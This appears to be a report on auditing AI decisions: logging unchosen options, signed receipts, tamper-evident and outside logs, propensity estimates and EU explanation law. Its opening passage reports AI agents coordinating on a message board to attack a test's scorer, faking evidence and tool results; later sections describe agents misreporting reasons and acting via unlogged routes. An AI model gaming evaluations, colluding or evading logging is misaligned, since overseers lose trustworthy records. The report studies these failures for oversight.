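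The agents' written reasoning points the same way. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and tag every motive it found:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| a solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
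| opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several motives. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose a primary one, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want records of other attempts to learn about the scorer.

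One agent's behaviour provides evidence beyond its stated reasons. This agent, a leading coordinator on the message board, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. It sent other agents to check, and seemed to lose interest in the attack after they found no connection. We would expect this if the hope had motivated it.

The reasoning also doesn't read like excuses meant to make the agents look good. Agents wrote openly about faking evidence, and one acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A search found no evidence that agents manipulated their own chains of thought to fool the scorer.

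The investigators are only moderately confident, partly because they didn't have time to check the tags carefully. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often made mistakes and uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded tool results. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they may have missed subtler ones.

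The tags also don't rule out another explanation. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main period of the attack quickly joined the attack. An agent might have joined mainly because hundreds of others were joining, and written about the scorer because it had just read messages about it. GPT-5.6 Sol would still have tagged that agent as wanting information about the scorer.

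Resampling could help separate these explanations. Researchers could repeatedly restart an agent from the moment it found the message board, either with the original messages or without any sign that others were joining, and compare how often it took part. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this for about 95% of the agents, because those ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't query it either.

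## How can a system record the actions it did not take?

Investigators who can't rerun a system have to rely on what it stored while running. Most systems store the actions they took. Storing the actions they didn't take is hard unless the program already holds a list of its options, in which case it is easy.

### Scores, search trees and open-ended choices

The loan system can easily record the actions it did not take, because it computes a score for each of its three actions before it picks one. It only has to write the two other scores to a file. The lender whose program reads a list of rules in order has the same three actions but no scores. When that program refuses our applicant at the first rule, it can accurately record only that the first rule applied and that it didn't check the others.

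A game-playing program has a list of legal moves but examines only some of them. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game became famous because it looked unlike a human move. AlphaGo chose its moves by building a tree of possible continuations. One neural network estimated how likely a human expert was to play each move, and these probabilities guided the search. A second network, together with fast simulated games, estimated who would win from the positions the search reached. After the game, the researcher David Silver looked up the program's calculations for move 37 and found that it had put the probability of a human playing there at one in ten thousand.

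A reader could easily mistake that figure for the chance that the move would win. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low probability. Someone who saw only the probability might think that the program had blundered. A useful record would include both the probability and the estimated value of each move, with an explanation of what each one measures. It would also list the legal moves that the search never examined. Rerunning the search later might not recover that list, because the search sampled moves partly at random.

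An agent built on a language model has no list of possible actions. It acts by writing text, which can be a message or a call to a tool with any arguments. An agent handling our applicant's file could ask for a payslip, offer a smaller loan or write to her bank, and nobody could list everything else it might do. The model's scores for possible next tokens don't provide such a list, because an action usually takes many tokens and the model computes these scores only along the sequence it writes. The model may mention one or two alternatives in its reasoning, or none.

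### A decision record for the loan

A full decision record for our applicant would add several fields to the inputs, scores, action and time in the lender's file:

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| record number | 4182 | reveals a gap if someone deletes a record |
| inputs | L = 1, D = 1, S = 1 | preserves what the system was given, even if the lender later corrects her file |
| model version | 3.2, with a hash of the formulas | identifies the system to rerun |
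| options | refuse, refer, approve | shows that a smaller loan was not available |
| scores | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | shows how close each option came |
| selection | refuse, highest score wins | links the scores to the action |
| time | 5 October 2026, 14:02:11 UTC | places the decision before or after other events |
| signature | made with the logging service's secret key | reveals later changes to any field |

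A hash is a short string computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash. The model version matters because lenders update their systems. If a later version scored approval higher, rerunning her file might produce an approval, and without the version number the original refusal would look like a malfunction. A system that chose partly at random would also need to store each action's propensity, the probability that the system would choose it.

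*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) bases the contents of a record on what an auditor has to establish: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. In the paper's example, an agent emails a customer. The log shows the email but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, or that a person had approved the second one. The auditor then can't tell whether the email was ordinary or a way around the policy.

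They also prove that if a policy depends on a field that the record omits, nobody can decide from the record whether the system complied, however many events the record contains. Suppose our lender's policy requires a human review whenever refusal beats referral by less than 0.1. The record above shows a lead of 0.2, so the refusal complied. If the lender had stored only the winning score of 0.7, nobody could tell whether it complied. Nian and colleagues concentrate on actions such as tool calls, file operations and approvals. Their framework would require the record to include an option that the system scored but never attempted only if a policy referred to that option.

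A program called Aegis checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record that includes a hash of the previous record. If someone changes an old record, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a language model often takes to respond. The test did not measure whether auditors could answer their questions from the records.

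Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, asks more of a record. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, know what it may be relied on for, work it out again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses:

- what someone claimed, and who claimed it
- why the matter was not already settled
- what material the decision used
- who or what decided
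- which rule applied, and how
- what status resulted, where it holds and for how long
- what that status does not establish
- what must stay true for it to hold
- whether anyone can repeat the decision, and which parts can't be repeated
- where and on what grounds someone can challenge it

Our loan record covers the material, the rule and the result fairly well. It doesn't state that a refusal doesn't prove the applicant would have defaulted, or include where she can complain. None of the ten questions is directly about what the alternatives were. This omission hardly matters for the loan system, because anyone who can repeat the calculation will get the 0.5 for referral. It matters more for a language-model agent, which has no such formula.

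Brandes tested an existing record format on three invented records and 164 faulty variants of them. The format's basic check rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, including ones with empty answers. Brandes also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content. The official format has no place for answers to four of the ten questions, including how to challenge the decision, and only two statements addressed any of those four in free text. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, so the exact count is less certain than the general pattern.

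### Giving the agent a list of options

One way to handle an open-ended choice is to turn it into a choice from a finite list. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a software layer that receives a goal, gathers ways to achieve it, removes those that break a policy, ranks the rest and selects one. In the running example, a compliance officer asks for a regulatory report on a European dataset. The layer rules out an American service because the data must stay in Europe, and a cheaper cloud model because the data are personal. It then ranks the remaining options, which are the dataset's own summary function and a program on the company's computers.

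The layer stores each choice as a decision artifact. This is meant to contain the goal, the versions of the policies, the circumstances at the time, all the candidates, the selected plan, the rejected candidates with a reason for each, and the scores or other evidence behind the ranking. Chernov compares it with the log from admission control, a common kind of software that receives one proposed action and either admits or rejects it. The comparison uses six questions an auditor might ask:

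| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | yes | yes |
| Which candidate carried it out? | yes | no |
| What else did the system consider? | yes | no |
| Why did it reject each alternative? | yes | yes |
| Was an alternative available that complied with policy? | yes | no |
| Can someone derive the decision again from the record and check it? | yes | no |

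The six-to-two result follows almost entirely from the designs. An admission controller receives only one proposal, so its log can't record others, as Chernov acknowledges.

The tests used ten policies from Gatekeeper, a public library of rules for Kubernetes, which is software for running programs across many computers. For each policy, Chernov took the candidates from the library, which supplies one example that complies and one that doesn't. All ten selections could be derived again from the artifacts alone. But only one candidate in each pair was allowed, so the tests never required ranking two permitted options. They therefore didn't cover a case like our applicant's, where referral was permitted but came second.

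Chernov says that the evaluation didn't measure ranking or candidate gathering. The prototype fully recorded three of the artifact's seven intended contents, partly recorded another three, and left out the circumstances. Candidate gathering deserves the most attention, because an option that the layer never generates won't be listed as rejected. If nobody registers "offer a smaller loan" as a candidate, the artifact will look complete without it.

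### Recording what the software blocked

Other designs let the agent propose any action and record the proposals they block. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) describes a software library that developers wrap around an agent's model calls and tool calls. Each call becomes a node in a tree, linked to the step before it. Before a call runs, the library makes checks such as the remaining budget, the tool's arguments and whether a person has given any confirmation the policy requires. If a check fails, the library blocks the call and adds a refusal node, which records the kind of action and a hash of the request.

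If a language-model agent tries to approve our applicant's loan without the required confirmation, the refusal node shows what kind of action it attempted and at what point in the run. The hash doesn't reveal the amount or the applicant's name, but an auditor who finds the full request elsewhere can use the hash to confirm that it is the one the agent made.

Syed and Silaghi write that the tree therefore contains "alternatives that were considered but not executed", but this is true only of alternatives the agent attempted. If it thought about referring the applicant and then refused her without attempting the referral, the tree would contain the refusal but not the referral, unless the stored output of a model call mentioned it.

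In controlled tests, Syed and Silaghi altered stored records in 1,470 ways that changed their meaning, and the library detected all of them, with no false alarms for 120 permitted edits. The replacement of an entire record can go undetected unless someone keeps the original's final hash elsewhere. The library also can't record calls that bypass it. When the researchers deliberately wrapped only the model calls, all 120 tool events in that test were missing from the tree.

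The trials with commercial models are much less informative. Only 34 of 162 runs finished, mostly because of incompatibilities with the providers' interfaces. A corrected attempt ended after 20 runs because the fixed budget couldn't cover the full schedule. None of the tests examined whether an investigator could learn anything useful from the refusal nodes.

A log entry that records only that an action was blocked also doesn't explain why the software blocked it. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proposes a central program that approves or declines every change the agents want to make and logs the reason for each refusal. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000. One asks to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each request is acceptable alone, but together they exceed the budget by $5,000. The central program grants one request,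 declines the other and records that the declined request would have broken the spending limit. Sterling proves that each decision adds exactly one entry to a log from which nothing is ever deleted. The proof is about the design, and Sterling warns that real software has bugs.

### Asking the agent what it rejected

Checkpoints do not record alternatives that an agent considers but never attempts. To capture these, *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes a form, called an Agent Execution Record, that the agent fills in as it works. At every step, the agent writes what it intended, observed and inferred. It also saves each version of its plan. At the end, it lists the hypotheses it rejected, with the reason for each and the number of the step that ruled it out.

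In the main example, an agent at a cloud computing company investigates why users can't connect to a database. It concludes that one machine ran out of memory. Its record lists two hypotheses it rejected: an error in the system that translates names into network addresses, and a break in the network between machines.

The extra detail in the sample record lets a reader notice a problem that the final list of rejected hypotheses alone wouldn't reveal. The agent rejected a network break on the grounds that all the machines were reachable, citing step 1. But step 1 only looked up the machines' addresses, which doesn't show that they were reachable. The agent's first plan included a separate network check, but the agent replaced that plan after finding a fault on one machine, and none of the four steps in the record is that check. Vispute and Kadam don't remark on this, and the diagnosis may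 still be right.

The agent writes these fields itself, so they have the same weakness as any self-explanation. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge this and add an independent check on the actions. Separate programs capture the agent's tool calls, shell commands and file changes, and save them where the agent can't alter them. Another program compares these records with the agent's account and calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1. If the agent reports searching for data in Montreal while its tool call asked for Ashburn, the comparison reveals the mismatch. The comparison can't confirm that the agent considered a hypothesis, because considering one doesn't require a tool call.

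Vispute and Kadam also describe three ways to replay a record. A reader can step through it without running anything, a developer can repeat the original plan on the live systems, or a different model can work through the same case with the stored tool results. The last method shows whether a new model would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. But if the new model tried to run the missing network check, the record would contain no result for it, because nobody ran that check the first time.

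The paper plans an evaluation of the design, including expert ratings of 50 steps and replays of 50 incidents, but reports no results from it. The design has had a preliminary deployment on one agent that diagnoses faults.

### Signed statements that something did not happen

A missing log entry is weak evidence that an agent didn't do something, since the logging may have failed. *Counterfactual Receipts* proposes recording the inaction in a signed statement instead. Harris Abbaali, who makes NotaryOS, self-published the proposal in March 2026 and presents his product as the first public system to issue such receipts.

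A counterfactual receipt contains a claim, a signature, a period of time, a type, an observation boundary and a procedure for checking it. There are three types:

- **Inaction:** the agent could have taken a named action throughout the period but didn't. For every moment t in the period, a\* ∈ A(s) and a ≠ a\*, where a\* is the named action, A(s) is the set of actions available in the agent's situation at t, and a is the action it took.
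- **Constraint adherence:** everything the agent did during the period obeyed a named rule.
- **Non-selected path:** an alternative existed in some external form, such as a draft or a model's output, and was available but not chosen.

For our applicant, an inaction receipt could record that the system could have referred her between 14:02 and 14:03 but didn't. A constraint receipt could record that the system approved no loan above the lender's limit that day. If another program had written a recommendation to refer her, a receipt for a non-selected path could contain a hash of that recommendation and record that the lender didn't follow it.

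The observation boundary lists the tools, data sources and stages of work that the claim covers. If it includes only the lender's case-management software, the receipt does not cover an email the system might have sent to a reviewer. Within the boundary, a witness other than the agent has to record the available actions, observe the one the agent takes, check the claim against them and sign the result. The claim is unsupported for any period the witness did not fully observe.

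The sample receipt records less than these definitions describe. A user sends one prompt to three language models and picks Claude Sonnet 4's answer. The receipt records that the service had stored a hash of Gemini 2.0 Pro's answer and that the user didn't select it. The user made the choice, so the receipt doesn't show what either model decided against. The witness is NotaryOS's own service. It is separate from the models, but it also holds the signing key and runs the website for checking receipts, so anyone relying on the receipt has to trust the company.

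Abbaali claims that the product is fast enough for agents working in real time, but the essay includes no measurements or independent tests. Abbaali also concedes that a language model's possible actions are often only implicit, which makes it harder to distinguish inaction from a path the model did not select. An agent that refuses our applicant also doesn't write to her employer, delete her file or do countless other things, and somebody has to decide which of these the witness should monitor.

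## What does a record of unchosen actions prove?

Suppose our applicant obtains her decision record and it is genuine. It shows that the system scored refusal at 0.7 and referral at 0.5, and then refused her. She might draw any of six conclusions about the referral she didn't get:

- it was represented, meaning that the system had it as an option
- it was feasible, meaning that the system could have carried it out
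- the system didn't take it
- it came close
- it lost for a particular reason
- it would have turned out better or worse for her

The table compares the record with an attribution for the refusal score, a contrastive test that reruns the system with a changed input or a forced alternative, and a language model's stated reason for its own action.

| Claim about the alternative | Decision record | Attribution | Contrastive test | Model's stated reason |
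|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was represented | yes, if the entry predates the choice | no | no, the questioner names it | only if the model mentioned it before acting |
| It was feasible | only if the record includes a check | no | sometimes, in a planner or simulator | no |
| The system didn't take it | yes, for actions the record covers | no | no | no |
| It came close | yes, if the scores are comparable | no | yes | no |
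| It lost for a given reason | only if someone can apply the recorded rule again | partly, for the inputs behind one score | yes, if changing an input can test the reason | no, but it suggests what to test |
| It would have turned out better or worse | not alone; with outcomes and propensities, on average | no | only in a trustworthy simulator | no |

An action can be on the system's list without being possible. If every reviewer had gone home by 14:02, nobody could have carried out a referral, even though it was listed. The gap between scores is also a poor measure of how close referral came to being chosen, because the lender could multiply all three formulas by ten and widen the gap from 0.2 to 2 without changing any decision. A better measure is the smallest change to her file that would have produced a referral, which takes a contrastive test to find.

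The claim that a system didn't do something can be the hardest to support. For a single loan application, a genuine entry of "refuse" is enough to show that the program didn't approve it, because the program takes exactly one action. But suppose a lender claims its system approved no loan above the limit all month. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sorts such claims into supported, contradicted and undecidable. One authentic record of an oversized loan contradicts the lender's claim, but supporting it requires evidence that the records cover every loan.

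Zhao proves that a log written only by the organisation under audit can't establish that an action never happened. If a lender's log lists no oversized loans for a month, the system may have approved none, or it may have approved one that the lender left out. Anyone who reads only the log can't tell which happened and has to answer "undecidable". Signatures don't help, because they cover only the entries that the lender supplied.

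### Do receipts answer "why not that action?"

*Counterfactual Receipts* makes a stronger claim for these records. It says that explainable AI answers "why this action?" and that its signed receipts answer "why not that action?" with "cryptographic rather than interpretive evidence". This division is wrong about both receipts and explainable AI, whose contrastive methods were built to answer questions about alternatives.

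A receipt for a non-selected path shows that somebody stored an option that nobody selected. The sample receipt also has a field to confirm that the option was available, but no field for a reason. Its "would_have" field contains only the action that didn't happen, selecting Gemini 2.0 Pro's answer as the final output, and doesn't describe what would have followed.

In the demonstration, a user picks among several models' answers. Suppose one user rejects Gemini's answer because it contains an error, and another rejects the same answer because it is too long. Their receipts could be identical apart from times and identifiers, so nobody could tell from a receipt which reason applied.

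Either way, the reason is the user's, so the receipt doesn't show why Claude Sonnet 4 didn't take a different approach.

One question in the essay's introduction is whether a trading agent considered and rejected other trades, "and if so, on what basis?" A receipt could help answer the first part if the agent had put the other trades in writing. Adding a field for the reason wouldn't answer the second part, because the signature would prove only that somebody had supplied that reason. The receipt's real use is the narrower one of stopping a company from later denying that an alternative was under consideration.

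### Genuine records that mislead

Even an authentic, unaltered record can give a false picture of a choice, most simply by leaving out an option. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this in SWE-agent, a widely used harness (the software that runs a language model as an agent and writes the log). SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model proposed three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. The log would therefore show one proposed action instead of three. SWE-agent dropped replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

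Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps because a separate process kept its own log of everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with every program started and every file changed. They propose comparing the two logs, treating anything found only in the outside log as an omission and anything found only in the harness's log as a fabrication or a rewrite. With rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations, and the check for fabrications and rewrites raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The researchers also gave another harness a hash chain to protect its log, then made the harness falsify the log while writing it. The chain still verified in all 28 runs, so it detected none of the falsifications.

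An outside log still can't contain an option that the model never put into words. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) proposes another remedy, committing in advance to the set of records that should exist so that missing ones can be detected. In a test on 30 transactions, this method distinguished complete evidence from cases where the final entry was missing or private data was unavailable. If our lender committed to its list of three options each morning, a record with only two would be visibly incomplete. But the commitment can't reveal an option that the lender left off the list.

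A lender could also pad the list of options. Suppose it adds a smaller loan as a fourth option with a fixed score of 0.2. Referral never scores below 0.4, so the system can never choose the smaller loan. Every record would correctly show that the system scored the smaller loan and didn't choose it, and applicants might think the system could have chosen it.

Researchers don't seem to have measured how often organisations pad their options, but Brandes found similar behaviour in other required fields. One real statement of reasons from an online platform had "VIDE", French for "empty", where the platform should have given the facts it relied on. Brandes's own example records, for five unrelated kinds of decision, all had the same text about how to challenge the result. Software can flag text that repeats across records. Someone can also test whether an option is padding by searching for an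 input that makes it win. Trying every input takes only eight runs for the loan system but isn't possible for a language model. An option that has never won, such as an emergency shutdown, may still be real.

Another weakness is that a valid signature doesn't show when the alternatives were written. A lender could refuse the applicant on Monday, invent some alternatives on Tuesday and sign everything together, and the signature would be valid. Brandes compares late records to American administrative law, where courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and distrust reasons it adds later. Brandes's software flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, but it takes both times from the record itself.

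Timestamps are harder to fake when an outside party records them. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes a scheme in which services sign receipts for an agent's calls and publish them in a public log. The scheme uses the log's time to determine whether a signing key was still valid, so a service can't get around this check by backdating its receipts.

An outside clock can prove that the list of options in a decision record existed by a certain time, but not that the choice came later. Our lender's formulas run in a tiny fraction of a second, so the lender could run them privately, write a list that suits the result, log it, and only then make the official decision. The five-step procedure for checking a counterfactual receipt doesn't even compare the time of sealing with the time of selection.

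An agent may also misreport its reasons in its own record. Vispute and Kadam describe two runs in which an agent checks whether a database is accepting connections, once because it is working through the system from the top down and once because it has noticed a code in an error message. The tool calls are identical, so an independent log of them can't confirm either reason. Vispute and Kadam suggest looking across many records to see whether agents that report ruling out a fault ran the relevant checks. This would catch claims made without those checks, but an agent could run the right check and still have dropped the hypothesis for some other reason.

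People and models that read these records may not distinguish the agent's claims from other evidence. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to examine logs, cite passages from them, and say which of those passages had support beyond the agent's own words. All three overestimated the share of passages with such support, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

A recorded reason is worth more if someone can recompute it. A sample record by Chernov lists a summarising service as rejected because using it would break a rule about where data may be processed. An auditor who has the rule and knows where the service runs can check this. Chernov's test, which derived ten decisions again, was less demanding because it took each candidate's recorded pass or fail as given and repeated only the selection. If the software had wrongly failed a candidate, the derivation would still have succeeded. A separate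 test gives some reassurance, because the prototype's verdicts matched the policy library's in all 42 cases Chernov evaluated.

Finally, the record may not cover the relevant event. In a teaching example by Zhao, an agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao recommends sending important actions through a component that the agent doesn't control and comparing that component's log with the agent's. In Figuera's scheme, whichever service receives the call records it.

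Neither remedy works if the agent has another route. Figuera acknowledges that an agent that avoids the participating services leaves no receipts, and that services currently have no reason to participate. Dai and colleagues closed off other routes in their test by confining each run to a network whose only exit was through the outside log. A lender whose staff can also pass files to a reviewer by hand would find that much harder.

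### Outcomes that nobody observed

No record contains the outcome of an action that nobody took. Because the system refused our applicant, no reviewer read her file and she had no loan to repay. Her referral score of 0.5 isn't a forecast of what would have happened. It isn't a probability either, because her three scores add up to 1.5. The applicants the system did refer are a poor guide to her case, because they had little debt and she has a lot.

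Randomness can fill some of this gap. Suppose the lender changes its system so that it refers some applicants by chance and logs each person's propensity, the probability of being referred. It receives 1,000 similar applications and refers each with probability 0.2. Of the 200 people it refers, 150 repay. Each of them stands in for five applicants, so the estimated repayment rate if the lender had referred everyone is:

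(150 / 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.75

This method is called inverse propensity weighting. Its general formula for an action a is:

V(a) = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ / pᵢ

The sum covers only the cases in which the system took action a. The total number of cases is n, rᵢ is the outcome of case i (1 for repayment and 0 otherwise), and pᵢ is the propensity of action a in that case. An applicant who would repay after a referral contributes 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 1. An applicant who wouldn't repay always contributes 0. The estimate is therefore right on average.

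In this example the formula does no better than dividing 150 by 200, because everyone had the same propensity. It becomes necessary when propensities differ. Suppose that 500 applicants have little debt and a propensity of 0.4, and the other 500 have high debt and a propensity of 0.1:

| Group | Applicants | Propensity | Referred | Repaid | Repaid / propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| little debt | 500 | 0.4 | 200 | 180 | 450 |
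| high debt | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 30 | 300 |

Of the 250 people referred, 210 (84%) repaid. That rate is too high for applicants in general, because the system mostly referred people with little debt. The weighted estimate is (450 + 300) / 1,000, or 75%.

In 2013, Léon Bottou and colleagues described how to apply this kind of reasoning to advertisements on Microsoft's Bing search engine. Engineers could estimate how other settings for placing advertisements would have performed from logs of searches in which the settings had varied at random.

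If the propensity is 0, there is no estimate, because there are no outcomes to weight and the formula would divide by zero. The original loan system always takes the action with the highest score, so it never refers anyone with both a late payment and high debt. More records of its decisions wouldn't show how such people do after a referral.

Very small propensities are almost as bad. With 1,000 applicants and a propensity of 0.01, each repayment adds 10 percentage points to the estimated repayment rate. If the system happens to refer 14 people and 11 repay, the estimate is 110%.

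Even the figure of 0.75 depends on the logged propensities being accurate, which they wouldn't be if staff quietly removed unpromising files from the referral pile. It also comes from a period when reviewers had 200 files to read, and they might have been less careful with 1,000. And because it is an average over similar people, it doesn't show whether our applicant would have repaid. To obtain the figure, the lender would have had to treat similar applicants differently at random, which is easier to defend for a referral than for a refusal.

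### Using a record to test an explanation

A record can make a contrastive explanation more trustworthy by fixing the foil, which the lender could otherwise choose to suit itself. Our applicant's late payment counts twice as much when the foil is approval as when it is referral, so a lender that wanted to play down late payments could report only the comparison with referral. A rule that the foil must be the highest-scoring unchosen action in the record would prevent this kind of selection. Here the rule also selects referral, but the lender can't switch to a different foil when that would be more convenient. The applicant can still ask about approval as well.

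We can then test the explanation against the record. Our applicant's recorded scores of 0.7 and 0.5 differ by 0.2. This should equal the gap between refusal and referral for someone with no marks, plus her SHAP attributions for that gap, and it does. If the lender had computed the explanation on a different model, the total might not have matched.

A match is only weak support, because a refusal rule that adds 0.3 for each of the two marks would also match. Telling the two rules apart requires rerunning the system without the high debt. The record makes this a fair test because the hash of the formulas shows whether the rerun uses the version that refused her.

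If nobody can rerun the system, other people's records may be a substitute. The applicant's brother has the same late payment and short history but little debt. If the same version handled his application, his record already contains the system's decision for a case where only the debt is lower. This works only if a matching case exists and the lender lets someone see it.

An agent built on a language model may have no list of options from which researchers can pick a foil. But if the record contains the full text up to the action and identifies the model, they can resample from that point to see what else the model does. If it refers the applicant in 30 of 100 new runs and refuses her in the rest, referral is a sensible foil, and the propensity for referral in that situation was about 0.3. The model may still have refused her the first time without mentioning referral.

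## What do explanations give the people affected by a decision?

Our applicant can test an explanation against a decision record only if the lender has to give her one or the other. European and American law both entitle her to some explanation of an automated refusal, but neither requires the lender to tell her which other actions its system scored.

### The right to an explanation in data protection law

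The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

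A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit-scoring firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her a poor risk. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, so its explanation contradicted the decision.

The Court held that she had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The firm had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and in terms she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

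A counterfactual explanation describes how a decision would have changed if certain facts had been different. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it would have approved her if she had not made a late payment, and referred her if her debt had been lower. She would learn that referral is a possible outcome, but not that it ranked second for the application she actually submitted.

The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the words "actually applied". The lender that reads a list of rules in order makes the same decisions as the lender with three formulas, so both could send her the same statement. It would be true in both cases without describing either procedure.

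The Austrian court had also asked whether the customer must be able to check what the firm told her. Its expert thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her verify this, the expert would have added a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

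This assigns the checking to someone with more access than an applicant has, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend for complex models. It helps the applicant only if the regulator or court tests the system, and the judgment doesn't say how they should test it.

The Court also treated the credit profile that the firm had generated as personal data, which the customer could obtain through her ordinary right of access. By the same reasoning, a stored referral score of 0.5 would probably count as our applicant's personal data, so she could ask for it. But the GDPR doesn't require the lender to calculate or keep such a score.

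This right applies only to automated decisions. In an earlier case about the German scoring company SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. If a reviewer reads the whole file and makes up her own mind, the right probably does not apply.

### The AI Act's explanation and its logs

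The EU's AI Act covers some of those decisions. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from an organisation that took a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human made the final choice. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain, clearly and meaningfully, the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

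Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC interprets this to mean that the GDPR takes precedence. Article 86 would then matter most when a person makes the decision with an AI system's help.

It is hard to tell when Article 86 takes effect in practice. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force a week earlier. It postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems like our lender's and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in another chapter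 and was not postponed, so it formally applies already. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system yet qualifies.

The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in service before the new date, unless a system's design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the exemption means a private lender could keep its present loan system unchanged and never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation for it. The GDPR would still apply to the lender's fully automated refusals.

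The Act's logging duty was among the postponed provisions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the text with the new dates. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, detect substantial modifications and monitor how the system operates. Only remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, has a list of minimum contents:

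- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

There is no such list for loan systems. Article 12 does not mention scores or rejected options, so a lender could probably comply with a much less detailed log than the decision record described earlier.

Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, under a provision reproduced by DATUREX, a data-protection company. Banks keep them with the documentation that financial services law requires. The logging article itself gives our applicant no right to read them.

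### Can a local post-hoc explanation satisfy Article 86?

Article 86 doesn't name any method. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) published the most direct case against post-hoc methods, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, while the AI Act was still a draft. They point out that the organisation giving an explanation and the person receiving it often have opposed interests, so the organisation has a motive to pick whichever explanation suits it. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements from several areas of European law and concludes that current methods don't fully meet them, especially on correctness. Günther and colleagues have doubts about high-risk uses because they proved that many popular explanations rule out too little.

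BEUC argues that an explanation must help people recognise breaches of the law, such as biased data or ineffective human oversight, because otherwise they can't use their right to complain. No attribution method could do this alone. LIME can show that a score depends on a late payment, but it can't show whether the reviewer spent only four seconds on the file before signing the refusal.

The text of Article 86 poses a difficulty for BEUC's argument, because it entitles people to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of one decision, not to an audit of the lender. But BEUC is right that an AI system's role depends partly on how the people around it use it. If reviewers follow the system's recommendation in 99% of cases, that figure describes its role better than any list of inputs.

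The argument for post-hoc methods relies on the Court's remark about varying the data. BEUC argues that the Court's reading of the GDPR should guide the reading of Article 86 too. If so, a counterfactual explanation seems a reasonable way to state the main elements of a decision. It would be accurate for our applicant because it comes from running the real system. A bare list of SHAP values would be much harder to defend, since she couldn't tell what baseline the lender had used. So it seems wrong to accept or reject all local methods together. But Hinns and colleagues showed that lenders can cherry-pick counterfactuals too.

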